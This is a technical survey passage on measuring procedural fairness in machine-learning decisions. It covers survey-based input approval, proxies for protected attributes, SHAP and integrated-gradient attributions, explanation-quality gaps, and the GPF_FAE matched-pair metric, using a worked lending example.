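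Since one classifier worked for nearly everybody, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason in similar ways from the properties to the verdict, and disagree mainly about the properties. People disagreed most about cause and effect, which is a problem for counterfactual fairness because it needs a single agreed causal diagram. If the researchers are right, better evidence about causes could bring people's verdicts closer together. But the survey can't rule out that verdicts also influence how people judge the properties. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades might call them irrelevant for that reason.

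*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the exercise with 2,157 people and six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. A classifier fitted to the answers about one kind of decision predicted the answers about another with around 80% accuracy. Albach also replaced the property "relevant" with "increases accuracy". With some exceptions, that one rating predicted verdicts better than any combination of the other seven properties. People may therefore judge fairness more by accuracy than the list of eight properties suggests. Accuracy isn't their only standard, though, since 58% of the 2016 respondents still rejected race as an input when told it would make predictions more accurate.

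### Whose judgment counts

Bian and You object that these metrics are expensive to compute, that people's judgments may change, and that respondents' own prejudices can affect the score. The third objection is somewhat justified for the 2016 survey, which had 84 white respondents and 16 others, three of them Black. They were judging inputs to a prediction that ProPublica had called biased against Black defendants. The researchers did not claim that Mechanical Turk workers were the right people to ask. The same formula can be used with a panel of experts or former defendants, but the score may differ.

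Politics affects the answers more clearly than most other traits do. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* found that very conservative respondents rated inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, and that very liberal respondents reacted more strongly to news of a disparity. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed 329 people about bail and again found that left-leaning respondents thought the use of an algorithm less fair, whatever the input. Judgments also varied with personal experience close to the decision, measured by questions about bail hearings and jury service. Albach, however, found a significant demographic effect in only five of 56 fairness judgments.

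Left-leaning and right-leaning respondents ranked the inputs in the same order, which helps a court that wants to know which to drop first. But their levels of approval differed, and the metric depends on those levels.

A more recent survey produced the same order. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans which inputs a model that predicts reoffending should use. Criminal history had the support of 91.5%, age 35.5%, sex 17.5% and race 6.0%. Support for using race was 21% in 2016, but the drop may not reflect a change in opinion, because the new survey asked one question at the end of a longer task and recruited only people with a bachelor's degree.

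In the main part of that study, participants saw pairs of defendants with very similar criminal records, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk. They called the difference in ratings fair in 54% of cases when they saw only the records, and showing them race, sex or age did not significantly change that rate. Some participants explained their answers. In 62% of the 66 comments that mentioned age, participants used it to justify the difference, often arguing that a younger person has more years left to offend. So people may accept an argument from age in a particular case, even though only about a third of the sample wanted age in the model.

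Nguyen and colleagues paid each of their 234 participants $3.70, or less than $900 in total before bonuses. Cost is a weak objection for a model with nine inputs, but a much stronger one for a model with thousands of inputs, or one that works on raw images, where a single pixel means nothing to a respondent. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) automates the choice of inputs, but somebody still has to choose the "unfairness weight", which sets how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy.

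The best reply to these objections is that people's judgments contain information the data lack. Hardt and colleagues had shown with their two imaginary scores that identical statistics can describe a model most people would accept and one they would reject. Telling such cases apart requires knowledge about the inputs, such as whether a person chose them or whether they are private. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* presents the surveys as a source of this knowledge. It is sensible to ask people whether an input is acceptable and use the data to measure its effect on accuracy and disparity, which people are bad at guessing. A poll can't prove that the majority is right, but a list of forbidden inputs drawn up by a legislature or a developer also rests on somebody's moral judgment.

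### Dropping the protected attribute

Survey respondents rated race the least fair input, so removing it is the quickest way to raise a model's fairness score. Researchers call this intuitive remedy *fairness through unawareness*. Bian and You note that it is weak because proxies for the removed input remain among the others.

The remedy can change little if the lender awards the bonus point by postcode. Suppose 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the favoured postcodes at every income level. At income level 2, the lender then approves 18 of the 20 applicants from B and 2 of the 20 from A, compared with 20 and 0 under the original bonus rule. A survey about income and postcode would not mention the group.

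Removing the worst proxy may not be enough either, because weak proxies can combine into a stronger one. If three independent inputs each predict a person's group correctly 80% of the time, their majority vote is correct about 90% of the time. Respondents who judge inputs one by one cannot object to the combination.

Deleting the attribute can even do harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes an algorithm that decides whether a patient needs medical care. If the error rate from medical records alone is balanced between income groups, leaving out the patient's income group increases both error and unfairness. If the error rate is skewed towards one group, the effect of leaving out income group depends on how much the designer values accuracy and fairness. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example needed race as an input to stop overcharging one group. The approval metric can't reflect such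 an improvement, because adding an input never raises the apriori score.

### How the model uses its inputs

Two classifiers with the same inputs have the same apriori score, even if they use those inputs differently. For example, a model might rely on the employer's income figure for group A and the tax office's figure for group B. Nearly everyone would presumably approve of both figures, so this model would score as well as one that averages them for everybody.

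In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, with 1,193 participants in all. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated everyone alike regardless of group, while others read about one that favoured historically privileged people over similar candidates or defendants, or one that favoured historically marginalised people, as the lender's bonus rule might. Across political and racial lines, participants approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged.

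Liberals and conservatives disagreed about algorithms that favour marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated such an algorithm as highly as one that treats groups equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as one that favours the privileged. In bail decisions, participants from racial minorities and from the majority divided in the same way. Telling participants that the system had a history of injustice did not change their views of such an algorithm. Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

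An algorithm that favours the privileged and one that favours the marginalised can use the same inputs, a person's record and group. If a survey asks only whether race is fair to use, respondents who accept its use for one of these purposes but not the other cannot say so.

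## Feature attributions as a record of the decision process, 2017 to 2024

Wang and colleagues object that survey-based metrics leave out how a model turns its inputs into a prediction. Feature attributions are one way to study this process, and two 2017 papers introduced the best-known methods for computing them, SHAP and integrated gradients.

### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its players. Each player gets the amount that they add on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the prediction as the earnings. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ inputs in the set $F$, the attribution of input $i$ is

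$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Under the lender's bonus rule, the score is the income level plus one point for members of B. Over all 200 applicants, income averages 2.2 and the bonus 0.5, so the average score is 2.7. For an applicant from A at income level 2, learning the income lowers the expected score from 2.7 to 2.5, and then learning the group lowers it to 2. Learning the group first lowers the expected score to 2.2, and then learning the income lowers it to 2. In both orders, income contributes −0.2 and group −0.5.

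| Applicant at income level 2 | Average score | Income | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 2.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| From B | 2.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 3 |

The rule counts income the same way for both applicants and favours B by one point. The attributions for group are also −0.5 and +0.5 at income level 3, where both applicants get the loan.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that split a prediction into a sum and have three properties. The attributions and the average prediction must add up to the actual prediction. A missing input must get zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. An exact calculation must cover every subset of the inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type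 of model.

### Integrated gradients and the reference input

A *gradient* is the rate at which a prediction changes when one input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why gradients alone make poor attributions. Suppose a prediction rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however much further the input rises. For a person whose input is 2, the gradient is zero, although that input is the only reason the prediction is 1.

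Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, also called the baseline, to the person's actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the model's prediction for the person and its prediction for the reference. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the calculation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

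A black picture is a suggested reference for images, but there is no obvious blank loan applicant. For example, two applicants may both have income level 2 but belong to different groups, with A coded as 0 and B as 1. If the reference is a level-1 applicant from A, group contributes 0 for the applicant from A and +1 for the applicant from B. If the reference comes from B, the contributions are −1 and 0, so the same bonus for B now looks like a penalty on A. If each applicant has a reference from their own group, both contributions are 0 and the attributions no longer show the unequal treatment. Comparing two people therefore requires the same reference for both, as in the CEC score of *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026).

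SHAP and integrated gradients can also divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They argue for integrated gradients partly with their own uniqueness proof, but other researchers later found counterexamples to it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four new sets of conditions that single out the method, though such proofs rule out other methods only for someone who accepts the conditions.

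Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions, even if their internal calculations differ. Attributions that meet this requirement record how predictions depend on inputs, but not the full "internal decision process" in Wang and colleagues' definition of procedural fairness.

### Correlated inputs and other choices

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average prediction among people who share the known inputs. To make it easier to calculate, they then suggest assuming that the inputs are independent, so that the unknown ones can come from anyone in the data. The two versions differ for the lender because group A is richer. Learning that an applicant belongs to A also raises the income one would expect. A further choice is whether to explain the score or the final decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.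 These are the Shapley values of the same bonus rule for the same two applicants at level 2:

| What the analyst explains | Income, A | Income, B | Group, A | Group, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, inputs treated as independent | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score, averages over applicants who share the known inputs | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Decision, inputs treated as independent | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

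Only the first row shows that the rule counts income equally for both applicants. The second row attributes part of the effect of income to group and part of the effect of group to income. The same version can even assign a nonzero attribution to an input that the model never uses. For example, under the common rule, which ignores group, it gives group +0.1 for the applicant from A and −0.1 for the applicant from B.

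Treating inputs as independent also has a drawback, because it tests the model on combinations that may not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that combinations unlike anything in the training data lead to misleading attributions. But such combinations can also be informative. In the earlier example of loan files with two identical income figures, mixing figures from different people shows which figure the model uses for each group. Averages over real files can't show this, because they split the credit equally between the two figures.

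### Which inputs cause an outcome gap

Researchers use attributions to ask which inputs cause a gap in outcomes, whether explanations are equally good for each group, and whether a model makes decisions in the same way for each group. They often treat these questions as one. For instance, Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues as evidence that minorities get worse explanations, but that paper's method traces the sources of a gap in outcomes.

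That method, from Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, amounts to averaging each input's Shapley values over the members of each group and subtracting one average from the other. If $\Phi_i$ is the difference for input $i$, then

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = E[f(x)\mid s=A] - E[f(x)\mid s=B]$$

When $f$ is the decision itself, the right-hand side is the signed demographic parity gap. For the lender's common rule, income accounts for the whole gap of 0.20. For the bonus rule, income contributes +0.20 and group contributes −0.20, and these cancel to give a gap of zero.

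Begley and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Adult dataset, a standard test set of 1994 American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed most to their first model's accuracy and heavily to the gap between men and women. They then trained a correction to bring the model close to parity. In the corrected model, sex and relationship (a person's role in the household) almost perfectly offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs, so the correction worked much like the lender's bonus.

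The researchers also calculated how much each input added to accuracy, so their method is useful for deciding whether an input is worth keeping. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) later added statistical tests to the approach and, on census income data, identified age, working hours and marital status as sources of unfairness between the sexes. Neither method shows whether those sources are legitimate.

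### Whether explanations are equally good for each group

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, give the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. If explanations reveal this for male patients but list plausible symptoms for female patients, doctors will overrule the model for the men and trust it for the women. The women then end up with worse diagnoses, even though the model makes the same mistake for both sexes.

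Dai and colleagues measured four aspects of quality:

- *Fidelity*: the inputs that the explanation ranks highest really do drive the prediction.
- *Stability*: similar people get similar explanations.
- *Consistency*: repeating the calculation for one person gives a similar result.
- *Sparsity*: the explanation relies on few inputs.

Dai and colleagues compared groups on these measures using three datasets, two kinds of model and six explanation methods. Of 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) found a statistically significant difference, compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% level. Differences were significant in 33.3% of the tests of integrated gradients and 29.6% of those of SHAP, compared with 3.7% for the best method. Fidelity and sparsity differed most often. Dai and colleagues point out that a difference in sparsity need not be a fault, because the model may actually use more inputs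 for one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a parallel study of fidelity, concluded that there may be no single remedy that works everywhere and that users should be told about the remaining gaps.

In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) used explanation quality to measure procedural fairness. They chose this over comparing the attributions themselves because they thought that explanations naturally vary between people and that only an expert in the field could tell which differences indicate bias. Comparing quality does not require such expertise. They measured quality by fidelity, which here means the loss of accuracy when the model no longer receives the input that the explanation ranks highest.

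Their first metric, ratio-based explanation fairness, compares the share of each group that gets a high-quality explanation. Let $q=1$ if a person's explanation is among the best $K$ per cent overall:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}} = \left|P(q=1\mid s=A) - P(q=1\mid s=B)\right|$$

The groups could have equal shares while one group's explanations are much better within the top $K$ per cent. Value-based explanation fairness therefore compares the average quality $Q$ of the two groups' explanations there:

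$$\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}} = \left|\operatorname{mean}(Q \mid q=1, s=A) - \operatorname{mean}(Q \mid q=1, s=B)\right|$$

Zhao and colleagues also designed a training method to reduce both kinds of unfairness, the Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA). A neural network turns each person's inputs into an internal list of numbers, its *representation*, and predicts from that. In each round of training, CFA finds the most important input for each person, hides it, and calculates a second representation without it. The network then learns to minimise

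$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,(D_{\text{full}} + D_{\text{hidden}})$$

The two distances $D$ measure how far apart the groups' representations are among people with the same label, first with all inputs and then with the top input hidden. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these distances count relative to accuracy. If both distances are small, the groups' predictions should be similar and should change by similar amounts when the top input is hidden.

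The results for an ordinary network and for CFA, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | $\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$ | $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 83.5 → 87.2 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 4.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.7 |
| German credit | 63.3 → 70.0 | 39.8 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.9 → 12.9 |
| School results, Portuguese | 89.6 → 89.8 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 4.4 → 4.7 |
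| School results, maths | 88.6 → 91.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

CFA reduced the parity gap on three of the four datasets and $\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$ on three, but hardly improved $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ on any. On German credit, it nearly removed a very large outcome gap, but both explanation gaps widened. The rise in $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ may be noise, since that figure varied by about 9 points between runs. CFA still had the best overall score on all four datasets, because that score combines accuracy, outcome gaps and explanation gaps. On German credit, a fall of about 30 points in the average outcome gap outweighed a rise of about 5 points in the average explanation gap.

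Equal explanation quality across groups is weak evidence that a model uses the same decision process for each. Suppose a model relies entirely on income for group A and entirely on postcode for group B. Hiding each group's top input could reduce accuracy equally in both groups, and both metrics would then be zero.

### Whether the model reasons alike for each group

Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, compared average feature attributions across groups and found that they can differ even when a model's outcomes are fair. They designed a penalty for such differences, Group-Wise Attribution Divergence (GWAD), and trained networks with it, with an existing penalty for unfair outcomes, and with both. Penalising unfair outcomes usually reduced the differences in attributions too, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. The GWAD penalty tended to preserve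 accuracy, and using both penalties brought further improvement.

Begley and colleagues' sum may explain why the two kinds of fairness often improve together. If each input's average Shapley value is the same in both groups, the sum and the gap in average predictions are both zero. But the gap can also be zero when these averages differ between groups, if the differences cancel out, as they do under the bonus rule.

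But average attributions are a poor test of whether a model uses the same decision process for both groups. The common rule treats equal incomes equally, yet the average attribution of income to the score is +0.2 in group A and −0.2 in group B, only because group A has higher incomes. Penalizing that difference would push the lender away from a rule that already applies one standard to everyone. To tell whether attributions differ because of the decision process or because of people's circumstances, an auditor has to compare people from the two groups whose other inputs are similar, as Wang and colleagues' GPF_FAE metric does.

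How attributions are averaged matters too. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, trained a model on the Adult data and averaged the sizes of the attributions, ignoring their signs. Sex then seemed to matter almost equally for men and women. With the signs included, sex mostly pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction and men towards the favourable one.

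### A low attribution for the protected attribute

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* that a model's attribution for sex or race is not a reliable measure of its fairness. They imagine a model that ignores sex and makes predictions about four men and one woman. It is right about all four men, two of whom deserve the good outcome and get it. The woman also deserves it, but the model rejects her because of her other input. The true-positive rate is therefore 100% for men and 0% for women, although the attribution for sex is zero. Adding more men who deserve and get the good outcome would bring the demographic parity gap arbitrarily close to 1.

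Begley and colleagues observed something similar in real data when they compared their Adult model with a version whose output did not depend on sex. The two made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attribution for sex dropped to zero, while the attributions for marital status and relationship rose. The fairness values still summed to the remaining gap, so their total showed the disparity even though the value for sex did not.

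Papanikou and colleagues removed sex from models trained on the Adult data and on 2023 census data from two states. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions changed by very different amounts:

| Data | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.129 |

In the Adult data, where marital status and relationship are strongly correlated with sex, those inputs took over much of its role.

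A high attribution does not prove unfairness either, since the car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example needed race to set fair prices. Dimanov and colleagues also showed that developers can make explanations misleading, which is a particular concern when the audited company supplies them.

### How reliable attributions are

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had encountered such disagreements. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite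 method, or an admission that the respondent had no way to resolve it.

The disagreement can be large for the inputs that matter in a fairness audit. Papanikou and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's predictions for altered copies of one person's record. Among people in the Adult data with a favourable prediction, the average contribution of sex differed between men and women by 0.132 with LIME and by 0.014 with SHAP. In the Louisiana data the figures were much closer, at 0.216 and 0.194. The researchers also tested how each method ranked the inputs by replacing the top-ranked ones and observing how the predictions changed. Both methods did better than chance, so the test doesn't show which figure is right.

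*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same reference and fill in unknown inputs in the same way. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities, as in the three rows of attributions for the lender's bonus rule. The paper also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, so better software will not remove the problem entirely.

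*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found only a weak link between how well a model predicts and how good its explanations are. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, was the least robust of the three methods it compared.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations calculated after training can't be used to certify procedural fairness. They argue that certification requires knowing how the explanation would change if the person's group changed, and that data can't provide this without causal assumptions. An audit can still find evidence of unequal treatment. The attributions for the bonus rule provide such evidence, since group counts in favour of B in all three versions.

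Feature attributions depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of attribution method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings for people about whom all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between models built from decision trees, and 0.42 between those models and logistic regression. For 200 people in the Adult data, the main inputs were typically education, sex and age in the logistic regression, but marital status, relationship and occupation in a tree model. A fairness audit might therefore flag sex in one model and not in the other, although both made the same predictions about these people.

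Both explanations may be right, because two models can reach the same decisions in different ways, which a procedural metric is meant to detect. But part of the difference comes from the explanation method, since the gap between those two average correlations shrank from 0.26 with SHAP to 0.08 when Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets.

Two neural networks of the same design can produce different feature attributions. In Thackshanaramana's tests, the attributions of two such networks had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, against 10.0% for two tree models and 6.7% for two linear models. A lender could retrain its network, keep the same decisions for most applicants, and get a different result from an audit of its attributions.

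## Comparing explanations of matched pairs, 2024 to 2026

Average attributions combine differences in how a model treats two groups with differences in the groups' circumstances. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing only similar people. They released their metric, GPF_FAE (group procedural fairness, measured with feature attribution explanations), as a preprint in 2024 and published the journal version in February 2026.

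### From definition to score

Let $g(f,x)$ be the list of attributions for classifier $f$'s prediction about person $x$. A model has *individual procedural fairness* if similar people get similar lists:

$$d_e\big(g(f,x),\,g(f,x')\big) \approx 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad d_x(x,x') \le \delta$$

Here $d_x$ is the distance between two people's inputs, $d_e$ is the distance between their attributions, and $\delta$ sets how close two people must be to count as similar. The condition is much like Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, but it compares explanations instead of predictions.

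*Group procedural fairness* requires similar people from two different groups to get similar explanations overall. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the explanations for matched members of the two groups, the score is $d_e(E_1,E_2)$. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Draw 50 people at random from one group in the test data, and find each one's nearest neighbour in the other group. "Nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance between their inputs, after putting all inputs on a common scale.
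2. Do the same starting from the other group, which makes 100 pairs in all.
3. Calculate SHAP values for all 200 people.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of 100 explanations are.
5. Use a permutation test to find how often chance alone would put them that far apart. The resulting p-value is the score, and a model with 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

Drawing from both groups keeps one group's circumstances from dominating the sample. If an auditor of the lender drew only from group A, about 60% of the pairs would have income level 3. If the auditor drew from both groups, the share would be about 50%, as in the whole pool of applicants.

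The distance in step 4 has to cover more than averages. Take the earlier model that scores group A on the employer's income figure and group B on the tax office's, where the two figures always agree. With inputs treated as independent, the SHAP values for the two figures are:

| Income level | A: employer | A: tax office | B: employer | B: tax office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
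| 2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 3 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.60 |

In a matched sample with 30% of people at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 50% at level 3, every column averages zero, so comparing average attributions would show no difference between the groups.

Wang and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, defined as the largest difference between two samples' averages over a broad class of functions. In practice it is calculated from similarities. A *kernel* $k$ gives two explanations a similarity of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then

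$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{average } k \text{ within } E_1 + \text{average } k \text{ within } E_2 - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between } E_1 \text{ and } E_2$$

If the two sets of explanations have the same distribution, the average similarity between the sets is the same as the average similarity within each set, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is near zero. For the model with two income figures, using the kernel $e^{-\text{distance}}$, the average similarity is 0.587 within each group and 0.434 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.306.

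The permutation test checks whether a discrepancy of 0.306 is larger than chance would produce. It pools the 200 explanations, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new sets of 100 and recalculates the discrepancy. A typical shuffle gives about 0.01. None of 999 shuffles reaches 0.306, so a common formula gives a p-value of 1/1,000. The model therefore fails, even though it makes the same predictions for people with equal incomes.

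The lender's common rule passes. Two applicants with the same income have the same attributions, so the two sets of attributions are identical and the distance between them is zero. Every shuffle gives a distance at least that large, so the score is 1.

Comparing whole sets of explanations ignores who was paired with whom. Suppose the lender gives its extra point to members of B in the north and members of A in the south, and half of each group lives in each region. The lender then treats the two members of every matched pair differently, but each group has the same mixture of favourable and unfavourable explanations, so GPF_FAE would not detect the problem. Wang and colleagues define individual procedural fairness but leave measuring it to future work.

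### Models built to be fair and unfair

No real dataset records whether a model's process is fair, so Wang and colleagues built models whose process was known to be fair or unfair. They used their synthetic data and eight real datasets: Adult, German credit, COMPAS, Dutch census records, LSAT (law students), KDD (a larger American census file), a bank's marketing campaign and credit-card defaults. The protected attribute is sex in most of them, race in COMPAS and LSAT, and marital status in the bank data. They trained a small neural network ten times on each dataset, with different random seeds.

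The fair models used only inputs whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10. For COMPAS and LSAT, the limit was raised to 0.20 because too many inputs exceeded 0.10. For the synthetic data, the fair models used the two inputs that are unrelated to group membership.

For the unfair models, they required the attributions for the protected attribute to push the two groups' predictions in opposite directions, as when being male raises a prediction and being female lowers it. In four datasets, the gap in labels between the groups was small, so they first duplicated favourable cases from the advantaged group until it exceeded 0.10, and gave these versions names beginning with "Unfair". On COMPAS and LSAT, ordinary training didn't produce the required pattern, so they slightly rewarded the network for a wider demographic parity gap.

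| Dataset | Fair model: GPF_FAE | Fair model: parity gap | Unfair model: GPF_FAE | Unfair model: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Dutch | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LSAT | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| German credit | 0.525 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| KDD | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
| Bank | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.150 |
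| Default | 0.993 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The GPF_FAE scores separate fair models from unfair ones on all nine datasets, and German credit is the only odd result. But this was an easy test. The models were counted as unfair because their attributions for the protected attribute differed sharply between groups, and GPF_FAE is calculated from those same attributions.

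The assumption behind the fair models is weaker. Wang and colleagues assume that a model trained on "fair features" has a fair process, and they cite Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in support, even though they criticise that work for judging a process by its inputs. They select the features by correlation instead of by survey, but they still infer a fair process from the inputs. A network could combine inputs that each correlate weakly with group membership and use the result as a proxy for it.

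The choice of inputs also makes matching less necessary. If an input hardly varies with group, its attributions will have similar distributions in both groups even in random samples. Most of the fair models might therefore also have passed a simpler metric without matching. Matching is useful when the groups differ in relevant ways and the model applies one standard to both, as under the lender's common rule. The Dutch and COMPAS models provide the most useful evidence because their outcome gaps of 0.140 and 0.182 show that the groups' inputs differed in ways that affected the predictions.

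### When process and outcomes disagree

These are the clearest cases in which a model has procedural or distributive fairness but not both. Wang and colleagues use 0.10 as the limit for every outcome gap.

| Model | GPF_FAE | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, selected inputs | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS, selected inputs | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
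| COMPAS, ordinary training | 0.619 | 0.239 | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| LSAT, ordinary training | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.240 |
| Unfair German | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.093 |

The evidence that a fair process can produce unequal outcomes is reasonably good. The COMPAS model with three selected inputs exceeds the limit on all three outcome measures, although its explanations match almost perfectly. The Dutch model exceeds the limit on two of the measures.

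The evidence for the reverse, an unfair process with fair outcomes, is much weaker. The unfair German model only narrowly passes on equalized odds, at 0.093, and fails on demographic parity. All nine unfair models have a parity gap above 0.10, unsurprisingly, since several learned from data altered to have one. The lender's bonus rule, which produces no gap in approval rates, better shows that an unfair process can have fair outcomes.

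The result of ordinary training on COMPAS surprised Wang and colleagues most. The network used every input, including race, and had larger outcome gaps than the model with selected inputs, but its average score was still 0.619. In one run, with a score of 0.690, they plotted the attributions for 100 people from each group and found no clear preference for either group on the race input.

They present this as a counterexample to the survey-based metric. Most respondents in 2016 thought it unfair to use race, so any model that uses race has a low approval score. They argue that if the model's reasoning is still the same for both groups, unfair inputs do not imply an unfair process.

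The logic is sound, but the example proves only so much, for two reasons. First, a score of 0.619 means that the test didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Second, the two metrics measure different things. Respondents were judging whether a court may consider race at all, and someone who thinks it may not has no reason to change their mind on learning that the model used race even-handedly.

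### Small differences, other methods and cost

A useful score should also fall gradually as a process becomes less fair. To check whether GPF_FAE does, Wang and colleagues switched from neural networks to logistic regressions, where a single weight controls how much the protected attribute counts. They raised that weight from zero in 50 steps on each dataset, and the score fell steadily.

The weight on the protected attribute had to reach 0.2 on one dataset and 5 on another to cover the range. GPF_FAE can therefore rank versions of one model on one dataset, but a score of 0.3 on Adult need not reflect the same degree of unfairness as 0.3 on COMPAS. The sweep also leaves out proxies, since it changed only the weight on the protected attribute.

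They used the same regressions to see whether the choice of attribution method matters. Besides SHAP, they tried integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient. The three sets of scores had correlations close to 1 on every dataset.

That agreement is almost mathematically guaranteed. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input has an average of zero, as it does after the rescaling used here, and the reference input is also zero, then all three methods attribute to each input its weight times its value. Converting the sum into a probability adds only minor differences. The same agreement isn't guaranteed for a neural network, and attribution methods disagree when models are more complicated. The regression results therefore don't show that GPF_FAE would remain consistent if the methods disagreed as much as LIME and SHAP did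 on the Adult data in the study by Papanikou and colleagues.

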